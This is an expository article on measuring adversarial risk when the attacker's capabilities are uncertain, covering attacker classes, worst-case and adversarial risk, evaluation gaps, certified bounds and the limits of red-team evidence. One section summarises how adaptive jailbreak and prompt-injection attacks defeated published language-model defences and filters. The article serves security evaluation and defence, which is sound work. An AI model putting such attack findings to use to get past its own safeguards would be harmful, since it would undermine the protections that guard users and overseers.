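# Quantifying adversarial risk when the attacker's capabilities are uncertain or unbounded

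## Attackers, accidents and the meaning of risk

Adversarial risk is the loss a defender should expect from someone who chooses the most damaging action available. It matters for any system that people have a reason to make fail, such as payment networks, encrypted messaging, spam filters, and machine-learning models, which a carefully altered input can push into error. Any estimate of this risk depends on descriptions of both the system and the attacker, and defenders usually know far less about the attacker. A bank can inspect its own teller machines, but it may not learn what tools thieves have or how patient they are until money is missing.

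The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, its cause and its probability. Quantitative work mostly uses a fourth, expected loss, which is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. If a pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the failure would cost $2 million, the risk is $2,000 a year. People have calculated such expectations since the seventeenth century, but the word "risk" took on this sense only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a looser definition that combines how far an event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be.

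### Accidents and attackers

Expected loss works well as a measure of risk when the probabilities come from chance, but it gives odd results when a person can change them. Suppose a lock has a flaw, so that of the 10,000 other keys that fit the keyhole, one opens it. A neighbour who tries the wrong door by mistake gets in once in 10,000 times. If the neighbour is dishonest and would steal the $5,000 of goods inside, each mistake costs the owner 50 cents in expectation, and nobody would replace a lock over that. Now suppose a thief can find out which key works, perhaps by buying the same model and testing keys at home. The thief arrives with that key, and the expected loss is $5,000. Still only one key in 10,000 opens the lock, but that proportion no longer affects the expected loss.

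Ordinary testing tends to miss rare flaws. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look as if it never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it. People with no particular enemy in mind also study attacks, because if a powerful adversary tries hard to break a system and cannot, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either.

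Engineers call coping with random faults "programming Murphy's computer", after Murphy's law. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe the harder job of working over a network that an opponent controls, which may return answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary does this again and again. The repetition matters as much as the malice, because an attacker can repeat an attack that worked, while random faults do not recur because earlier ones did damage.

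One of Britain's largest banks issued teller machine cards that carried an encrypted PIN, but nothing tied that PIN to the account number. Until a criminal noticed, the flaw had presumably cost the bank nothing, and an analyst working from past losses would have put the risk near zero. Anderson and Needham recount that he then taught the trick to others, the fraud led to at least two criminal trials, and the bank had to move to fully online processing. *Schneider on Security* makes the general point that natural events cause component failures at rates beyond human control, while attackers respond to what they stand to gain. The frequency of attack therefore depends partly on the defence and on how much there is to steal.

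Multiplying small probabilities is also more dangerous when there is an attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is higher than the one in a billion that multiplication gives, because a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable them all. Safety engineers worry about such shared causes occurring by chance, but an attacker can look for one and bring it about deliberately, for example by starting the fire.

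### Describing an attacker

If the loss depends on who is attacking, a risk figure needs an attacker class, the set of attackers it covers. Security researchers more often call this a "threat model". Sources divide it slightly differently. Carlini and colleagues use goals, knowledge and capabilities, while *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, uses knowledge, constraints and computing effort. These categories fit under four headings: goal, knowledge, access and resources.

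The attacker's goal determines what counts as a loss. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results, or extract private information. Goals can also be narrower. The maker of a malware detector cares a great deal if a malicious program passes as harmless, but may not care at all about harmless programs being flagged as malicious.

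An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about it, including its defences, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and may only be able to send it queries. Many "gray-box" cases fall between these, such as an attacker who knows a model's general design but not its learned parameters.

Access means the parts of a system that the attacker can interact with. Someone who can alter a model's training data has different options from someone who can only type questions into the finished product. Designers tend to underestimate how much access attackers will have. Satellite television companies encrypted their signals, but customers had the decoders at home and could interfere with the messages passing through them. According to Anderson and Needham, attacks of this sort cost the industry hundreds of millions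 of pounds.

An attacker's resources are the time, money, computation and number of attempts available to them. A limit on any one of these is an attack budget. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that studies often treat knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent. A real attacker might have seen only a tenth of the training data, or be limited to forty attempts.

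A reported success rate for an attack means very little without a description of the attacker and of what counted as success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing such rates across attacker classes. One experiment may measure how often a hidden trigger, planted during training, makes a robot do exactly what the attacker wanted. Another may measure how much a printed patch in front of the camera degrades the robot's performance. Results of 60% for the trigger and 80% for the patch would not show that the patch is more dangerous.

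### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have an old convention for one of the four parts. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys. When creating a system, designers should treat everything else as public knowledge, though they need not publish it.

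With this principle, a defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows. Nobody can say how much an opponent will have learned in five years from a stolen device or a former employee, so the designer assumes the opponent knows everything except the secret, which should be small and easy to change. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that Kerckhoffs asked for replaceable keys in his third requirement, which people who quote the second often forget. Carlini and colleagues add that, in machine learning, an attacker who can query the system must not be able to work out the secret from its answers. The flawed lock fails the requirement for replaceable keys, since if every lock of that model opens to the same wrong key, an owner who hears that the secret is out can only replace the lock.

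The principle doesn't cover the other three parts, so a designer who assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system still has to decide what the attacker wants, what they can access and what resources they have.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"We don't know what the attacker can do" may describe any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, the defender knows the class of attacker but not its parameters. Suppose the thief in the lock example has no information about the right key and tries different ones. The chance of entry is 0.2% with 20 keys and 50% with 5,000. A defender who does not know how many keys the thief will bring cannot give a single figure for the risk, but can still plot the chance of entry against the number of keys.

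Cryptographers face the same gap when they do not know how fast an attacker's computers will be. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, describes the usual answer. Honest users' computing time is limited to a fixed, modest polynomial in the "security parameter" (roughly, the length of the key), while the attacker's may grow as any polynomial, however large. The scheme counts as secure if every such attacker has only a negligible chance of success, meaning one that stays small even when the attempt is repeated polynomially many times. This definition covers a whole family of attackers without a guess at their computing speed. However, the guarantee applies only to keys that are long enough, and by itself it does not establish whether 128 bits is sufficient.

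The problem is harder when the class itself is unknown, or when the defender has specified the wrong one. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter whose designers expected customers to forge the amount of credit on a token. They protected that amount but not the tariff, so a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit would keep a meter running almost forever. Stronger protection of the credit amount would not have helped.

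Experts make the same mistake. In 1982 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published a protocol for setting up a shared key between two parties, and nobody noticed its disastrous flaw for twelve years. A protocol that Needham co-designed in 1978 lasted seventeen years before Gavin Lowe found an attack on it. In both cases the attacker was someone with whom the victim had willingly opened an exchange. A reader who pictured only an outsider tampering with messages could have checked either protocol carefully and missed the flaw. Goldreich advises assuming nothing about the attacker's strategy, since the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will do something the designer did not envisage. He thinks the only justifiable assumptions are about computing ability. That is good advice about strategy, but designers still have to decide which parts of the world the attacker can affect, and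 the meter's designers got that wrong.

The opposite error also occurs. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing to do with real ones. Researchers have written a great deal about altering road signs to fool self-driving cars, but Carlini and colleagues say that few real adversaries may have a financial motive to do this.

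In the remaining case, a named resource has no limit. An unbounded attacker, in the usual sense, has infinite computing power but may be limited in other ways. Consider a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN. If the bank picks PINs at random and the card holds no trace of them, an attacker with infinite computing power has the same 3 in 10,000 chance as anyone else, because the limit that matters is on attempts. If the card carries the PIN in encrypted form, that attacker may be able to recover it at home, and the three-guess rule stops mattering. Kerckhoffs recognized this difference in 1883. His first requirement, in the translation that Gantmann and Akhawe reprint, was a cipher "practically, if not mathematically, indecipherable", meaning he would accept one that held against enemies with finite time.

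An attacker is uncertain when the defender does not know its strength or aims, so an uncertain attacker may be quite weak. The defender can choose to treat that attacker as unbounded in some resource to be safe, but doing so is sometimes expensive.

### Why some limit always remains

It may seem safest to go all the way and assume an attacker with no limits of any kind. The trouble is that the answer is then the same for every defence. Mickens (2014), in *This World of Ours*, a humorous column, sorts all adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. Against the latter a good password and some common sense will probably do, and against the former nothing will. He means it as mockery of elaborate threat models, but the logic holds: if the expected loss is total whatever the defender does, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one defence to another, or to any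 defence at all. (Real intelligence agencies have budgets and other targets, so even they are not this attacker.)

In machine learning, the problem with an unconstrained attacker is partly one of definition. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attacker could tamper with the model's stored parameters, or change an image so much that it shows something else. Someone who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog has not fooled a classifier that answers "dog". Researchers therefore limit the change, often to a small amount per pixel, and ask what an attacker can do within that limit. They also need the limit to keep their claims testable, because without a stated set of allowed attacks, a claim that a system is "robust" is either refuted at once by some absurd attack or too vague for any experiment to refute.

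### Probability, worst case and guarantee

Even when people agree on the class of attackers, they use "the risk" to mean different quantities. For the flawed lock, 1 in 10,000 is the probability that a random key opens the door. The worst case is that the door opens, regardless of how often that happens. A guarantee is a proved statement about every attacker in the class, for instance that anyone who brings at most three keys and has no information about which key works has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

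*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the corresponding distinctions for machine learning, between average loss, worst-case loss and adversarial risk. A model with a low average loss can do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. The worst case over every possible input matters if a single catastrophe is unacceptable, but finding it may mean searching an impossibly large space. Adversarial risk is a compromise that averages over the inputs that occur, counting for each one the worst loss an attacker could cause within the stated limits.

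Testing alone cannot guarantee robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, while testing shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers publishing defences they had tested against fairly weak adversaries, only for stronger attacks to break those defences.

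Proof does better, but only under certain conditions. Almost all of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, and Goldreich justifies the assumption only by the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Researchers have also disagreed sharply about how useful such proofs are in practice. When Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style was often of limited relevance to cryptography, Goldreich (2006) replied that their claims were "utterly wrong". He is right on at least one point, that a proof replaces a vague worry about a whole system with a precise worry about one well-studied assumption. But a proof covers only the part of the system that someone has modelled. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of failures in banking systems and utility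 meters, which found that the great majority came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management, so a perfect cipher would have prevented few of them.

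## Adversarial risk for a specified attacker, and why tests understate it

Once a defender has fixed the attacker class, adversarial risk is a definite number, although usually nobody can compute it. Uesato and colleagues give formulas for average loss, worst-case loss and adversarial risk, and an image classifier is the easiest system to follow them with. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, and loss(x, y) for the harm that follows when the classifier sees x and the truth is y. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected risk is the average over the images that turn up in use:

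expected risk = E[ loss(x, y) ]

A tester can estimate this from a random sample of images, and the estimate has no built-in tendency to come out too low. The worst-case risk is the largest loss on any image that could occur:

worst-case risk = max of loss(x, y) over all possible pairs (x, y)

With a loss of 0 or 1, this equals 1 for any classifier that makes even one mistake, so it cannot distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. Finding it by search would also require the correct label for every possible image, and people build classifiers because they lack those labels.

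Adversarial risk keeps the average over cases but lets an attacker alter each one:

adversarial risk = E[ max of loss(x′, y) over all x′ within distance ε of x ]

Here ε is the attack budget, which in this case limits the size of the change. If ε is small enough that no permitted change turns a cat into a dog, the original labels stay correct and the tester doesn't need new ones.

Nothing in the formula depends on images. Let A(x) be the set of actions open to an attacker of class A in case x, and the same expression covers a lock or a bank:

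R(A) = E[ max of loss(x, a) over all a in A(x) ]

Limits on time, money or attempts can be modeled the same way, as restrictions on A(x). If the only permitted action is to do nothing, R(A) equals the expected risk, which *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) treats as a special case of adversarial risk.

The maximum is inside the average, so this attacker sees each case before choosing an action. An attacker who must choose a single action in advance for all cases is weaker. Suppose one key opens half the houses on a street, another key opens the rest, and a thief can carry only one key at a time. A thief who knows which house is next can always bring the right key, while one who must pick a single key for the whole street can enter only half the houses.

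### How the risk depends on the class

Suppose a system computes a score for each case and makes an error whenever the score is below zero. Without an attacker, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The attacker can lower any score by up to e. Lowering every score by e causes the most errors, so the system errs whenever the original score was below e. The adversarial risk is therefore Φ(e − 2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

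| Attack budget e | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 84.1% |

All four figures are correct for the same system, and they rise down the table. Enlarging an attacker class can never lower the risk of a given system. If class B can do everything that class A can, then A's best action in each case is also available to B, so the maximum over B's actions is at least as large as the maximum over A's. Averaging over cases preserves the inequality, so R(A) ≤ R(B). An upper limit on risk proved for a strong attacker therefore holds for every weaker one, and damage that a weak attacker has actually done is a lower limit for every stronger one.

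This ordering applies only when one class contains the other, so many pairs of attackers can't be ranked. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) orders attackers on image classifiers by what they know. An attacker who has the model's parameters outranks one who can only see its answers, because the parameters are enough to work out any answer. But an attacker with the training data and an attacker with access to the model's answers each have something the other lacks, so neither outranks the other, though an attacker with both outranks each of them. In the paper's survey of published attacks, knowledge of the model helped most, yet attackers without it could do almost as well if they knew enough about the training data or the training process. Hiding the model may therefore protect a defender less than it seems to if the training data is public.

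### Why definitions differ

Researchers define "adversarial risk" in different ways. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) compares four definitions for sorting inputs into two classes when the attacker may move each input by at most ε. The first is the share of inputs that fall inside the classifier's error region after that region is expanded by ε on all sides. The second is the same but always includes the expanded region's outer edge. The third represents the attacker as a fixed rule that gives each input a new position. The fourth lets the attacker replace the whole distribution of inputs with another, as long as nothing moves further than ε.

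The choice usually doesn't matter, because Pydi and Jog prove that all four definitions agree when the inputs are points in ordinary space and have a probability density. The definitions can differ when many inputs share the same position. Suppose half of all inputs sit at 0, the classifier errs on anything above 1, and the attacker may move an input by at most 1. The attacker can move these inputs as far as 1, where the classifier is still right. None of them count as errors under the first definition, but all of them do under the one that includes the edge.

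A more practical disagreement is about what counts as an error. All four definitions compare the classifier's answer with the correct label of the original input, so even a perfect classifier can have a positive adversarial risk. If the true class changes at 0 and the attacker moves an input from 0.5 to −0.5, the classifier correctly reports the class of −0.5, but this counts as an error. The risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart. Other definitions compare the answer with the correct label of the altered input, so a perfect classifier makes no errors. The right choice depends on which kind of error causes harm. If a forger changes a cheque from $100 to $900 and a machine correctly reads "$900", somebody still loses $800, so the answer should be compared with the original amount.

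### What a test measures

To compute adversarial risk exactly, a tester would need the best possible attack on every case. In practice testers run some particular attack f and average the loss it causes:

measured risk(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall obscurity:

obscurity(f) = adversarial risk − measured risk(f)

Since f is one of the permitted attacks, it cannot do more damage than the best of them, so obscurity is never negative. Running f on a million images instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the measured risk but does not bring it closer to the adversarial risk. In the example above, if the budget is 2, the adversarial risk is 50%. An attack that lowers each score by only 1 gives a measured risk of 15.9%, and the remaining 34.1 percentage points are obscurity.

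A low measured risk may mean that the system has few exploitable inputs, or that it has many and the attack rarely finds them. Many attacks on neural networks calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, then follow that slope. A defence can flatten or break up the slope without removing any exploitable inputs. Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers ask in advance whether the planned attack would find such inputs if they existed. They asked this about several published defences, then attacked the ones they suspected again with methods better suited to each.

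| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which shifts each image towards typical ones | 75% | under 10% |
| Guided denoiser, which cleans images before classification | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | no real drop |

Accuracy here is one minus the risk, so PixelDefend's measured risk rose from 25% to more than 90%, although the defence had not changed. The denoiser had won a public competition against over a hundred attacks, but those attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence they faced. Its good score was accurate for those attackers but did not show what a better-informed attacker could do.

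PixelDefend tested its defense with attacks on the complete defended system and attacks prepared against the undefended classifier, and the strongest attack was of the second kind. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who has the complete system can also run any attack prepared without it, so full access cannot make an attacker weaker. When it appears to, the attack on the complete system was probably not working properly.

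Adversarial training, in which designers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers, was the only defence in the table that held up. A second, quite different attack reduced accuracy only to 51%, and on just 0.2% of images did it succeed where the standard attack had failed. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive". Even with this defence, the model was right only 47% of the time under attack.

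### Tests that adapt to the defence

The same thing happened with language models. Their designers worry about jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give help it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for someone else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers adjusted to each defence and had plenty of computing power, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

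Two of the defences mark off or repeat the user's instructions so that the model does not lose track of them among untrusted text. Ready-made attacks from a benchmark got past these defences as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, ready-made attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted attacks 96%. Three of four filters let through over 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence depended on a hidden check. Attackers who knew nothing about the check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew its full design succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy gave only limited protection.

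More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because a success by any one of the hundreds of contestants counted as a success for the group.

These experiments show that successful attacks exist, but provide much less evidence about how much effort they take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, and they gave the attackers of the filters a good deal of help, including the filters' confidence scores. The twelve figures can't be used to rank the defences either, because the benchmarks differ. A filter that fails against this attacker may still be worth having, because it stops some unsophisticated attackers.

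By 2026 researchers broadly accepted that defences should be tested against attacks adapted to them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls this adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models, and recounts how Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate against a well-known defence by making three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation. Researchers apply it less consistently. For agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that earlier adaptive testing was limited in scope. Of three recent defences it discusses, one had faced adaptive attacks only in text, another had faced a fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and the third had faced no attacks tailored to it.

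Even a careful evaluation can test some defences harder than others. *RATION* (2026), which presents an access-control system for AI agents, reports attacks on that system that could run an agent up to 200 times per task and learn from each run. The rival defences did not face attacks optimized against them, and the paper warns that their figures may understate their vulnerability. Taking the defence into account also does not guarantee a strong attack. The paper reports that a fixed attack written with knowledge of the defence did worse than the benchmark's standard attacks, perhaps because the benchmark's makers had already refined theirs against another agent.

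Testers have recently begun using AI to search for attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing ones. Against one safety model, the new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests that the agents had not seen during development, compared with at most 50% for the older methods. A tester who used only the older methods would have understated the attack success rate by at least 30 percentage points. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

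According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), held-out attacks, which a defence's designers set aside, test whether the defence generalizes across some declared range, while adaptive attacks test whether it has changed where the weak points are. A defence could do well against held-out attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

Scoring errors can also make measured risk too low or too high. Measured risk cannot exceed adversarial risk if the scoring is right, but AI models often do the scoring, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that such judges fail to measure robustness reliably. If a judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the measured risk can exceed the true figure. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

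### When every attack fails

Suppose a tester tries n attacks and none succeeds. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a well-known medical rule for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is because, if the true probability is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 300 operations without a complication, the surgeon can be fairly confident that the rate is under 1%.

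Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculating that if a model gives no harmful answers to a benchmark of 520 prompts, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But the rule assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones and that trials are independent, and an attacker can break both assumptions.

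The flawed lock from the previous section shows the problem with the first. A tester who tries 300 random wrong keys will almost certainly find that none opens it. The tester can correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of such keys open the lock, but the thief brings the one key that works. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the harm under another, unless something links the two.

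The trials must be independent, which is easy to overlook. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is based on what happened with the last. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. If five independent campaigns fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%, and after a single failed campaign it is 95%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failed campaigns, and it would still apply only to attackers with the same skill, tools and time.

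For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system of filters against universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that nobody had found one in over 3,000 estimated hours of attempts. Counting each hour as a trial would have put the chance of success below 0.1% per hour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes two classes of attack, found in further testing, that could evade the earlier defences, and presents a stronger successor.

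The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in late 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although for one type of request the expert time required had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert time is a reasonable measure of progress as long as attackers need it.

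A failed attack can be good evidence that a system is acceptable if the tester knows how often the same procedure succeeds on other systems. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the success rate on weak systems, testers have to run the procedure on a system known to be vulnerable, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

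Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by running software on vast numbers of generated inputs. Testers can use statistics from a fuzzing campaign to estimate how likely the same fuzzer is to find something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, the estimate leaves that flaw out. The estimate therefore applies only to attackers whose tools are about as powerful as the tester's.

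### Certified bounds

Measured risk limits adversarial risk from below. A certified bound limits it from above:

measured risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ certified bound

In the scoring example, suppose the permitted changes can lower a score by at most 1, which makes the adversarial risk 15.9%. An attack that lowers scores by only 0.5 gives a measured risk of 6.7%. A proof that shows only that no permitted change lowers a score by more than 1.5 gives a certified bound of 30.9%. The defender sees the measured risk and the certified bound, and knows that the true risk is somewhere between them.

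To obtain such a bound, researchers usually replace the attacker's problem with an easier one that allows every permitted attack and some impossible ones. A computer can solve the easier problem exactly, and no permitted attack can do better than that solution, so it is an upper limit. This limit may be far too high, so designers also train models in ways that keep the solutions to the two problems close.

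The 3/n rule can be used for adversarial risk when each test case is certified. If a tester picks 1,000 cases at random and proves for each that no permitted attack causes an error, then with 95% confidence an attacker can cause errors in at most about 0.3% of cases. The proofs cover every permitted attack on the sampled cases, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the sampling, provided that the attacker cannot also choose which cases come up. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* gives a related result for models fitted to data. It estimates the adversarial risk for a stated set of actions by counting the data points on which some action causes a failure and those that sit exactly at the limit.

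A proven bound holds only for the class of attacks in the proof. A proof about small changes to each pixel does not cover rotations of the image, and statistical guarantees are limited in the same way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses gates that block unsafe actions by an AI agent. If designers calibrate a gate on harmless data so that the chance of an unsafe outcome is at most δ, that guarantee no longer holds once an attacker changes the inputs. The paper's corrected bound is δ + H·η, where H is the number of steps and η allows for the extra risk that an attacker with a given budget can create at each step. With δ at 1%, 20 steps and half a percentage point per step, the bound rises from 1% to 11%. At five points per step it reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk.

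Certificates also require a lot of computation. Fenaux and Kerschbaum considered provable defences for image classifiers impractical in 2024 because these defences multiply the computation needed for each answer by several orders of magnitude.

A well-known example of the gap between a proof and a working system is seL4, an operating-system kernel. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) recounts that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and that its verifiers wrote some 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that it keeps secrets confidential. Researchers then discovered Spectre, a weakness in processors that lets an attacker infer secrets from tiny differences in how long operations take. The proof contained no error, but it was about a model of the system that left out this kind of timing, so it had never covered attackers who could measure it.

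### Can anyone disprove a claim of insecurity?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, because the attack may not have happened yet, whereas a single successful attack refutes the claim that it is secure. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not show that the password is safe.

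The same applies to claims that a precaution is necessary. To refute "every secure account has a long password", someone would have to find a secure account with a short one, but nobody can observe that an account is secure. Herley concludes that precautions accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. For a person with 100 accounts and random passwords of moderate strength, following the advice to use a different password for every account would mean memorizing the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

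The argument against bare claims of this kind seems correct. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a spectrum, and that one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley does discuss claims about degrees of security and finds that most have the same defect, but "to whom" is a good question, because it may be possible to disprove a claim that names an attacker class. For instance, the guarantee for the flawed lock disproves the claim that a burglar with three randomly chosen keys will probably get in, and a certified bound of 5% disproves the claim that attackers in its class can succeed 10% of the time.

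Herley would answer that this is deduced from assumptions about the attacker, not from observation. Herley and van Oorschot (2017) hold in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that no one can rigorously prove a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks. Böhme agrees but is less discouraged, because each attack that gets past a proof reveals an assumption that the verifiers can add to the next proof. After Spectre, for example, they knew that a proof of confidentiality for seL4 also had to deal with timing.

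However, that process corrects errors in only one direction. Herley points out that a successful attack will show a defender who underestimated attackers the mistake, but no observation will do the same for a defender who overestimated them. Someone who assumes that burglars can copy any key from a photograph may keep paying for special locks forever, because every year without a burglary will look like proof that the locks work.

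Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. The claim "A sufficiently motivated attacker will get in" can't be tested, since one can always say that the attackers so far lacked motivation. A testable claim would be "Within a year, criminals will guess their way into 5% of the accounts with short passwords," because it could turn out to be false. Some precautions are hard to test this way. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, and if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would require observing millions of users for several years.

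## Scales for attacker strength

The attack budget e in the previous section's scoring example had no units. Real budgets are measured in units such as pixel values, guesses, dollars or months, and two risk figures are comparable only if their budgets use the same units. Some scales measure a single resource, while others combine several into one rating.

### Counting one resource

For image classifiers, the attack budget usually limits the size of the change to the image. A digital image stores the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A common budget lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, which most viewers would not notice. Another kind limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. Neither budget allows everything the other does. Faint noise across the whole picture can stay within the limit of 8 but break a ten-pixel limit, and a single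 bright dot can do the reverse.

Both are poor measures of how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by far more than 8, because brightness changes sharply at edges, yet a viewer sees the same photograph. Difference is even harder to measure in text, where changing one letter turns "now" into "not" and may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

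An attacker's attempts are easier to count. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products, gives the example of a terminal that asks for a secret number of at least four digits. All the digits must differ, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers, and the system refuses 14 of these because they run in sequence, like 7654. Six wrong entries lock the terminal for an hour, but the error count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. Finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or just under 42 hours.

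The average doesn't show the chance of early success, which is 1.2% in the first hour. The calculation also assumes that every number is equally likely, but people prefer numbers they can remember. If one user in ten picked the same number, an attacker who knew it would have a 10% chance of success on the first guess. A limit on attempts per account can also fail if the attacker doesn't care whose account it is. By guessing once at each of 5,026 accounts, an attacker can expect to get into one without triggering a lock.

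Cryptographers measure computation in bits of security. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. The secret number above provides just over 12 bits against someone who can guess without limit. The table shows how long a full search would take on one computer trying a trillion keys a second.

| Bits of security | One computer | A million computers |
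|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| 80 | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 128 | 11 billion billion years | 11 trillion years |

A millionfold increase in computing power offsets only about 20 bits of key length. A designer who may have underestimated the attacker's computing power by a factor of a million can therefore cover the error by adding 20 bits to the key, which creates very little extra work for honest users. Few other defences can make up for such a large error so easily.

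However, the number of bits describes the best known attack, so a new algorithm can lower it at any time. An attack with a manageable step count may also be impractical if it needs an enormous amount of memory. Finally, bits measure only attacks that work by computation, so they don't account for a thief who finds the key written on a desk pad.

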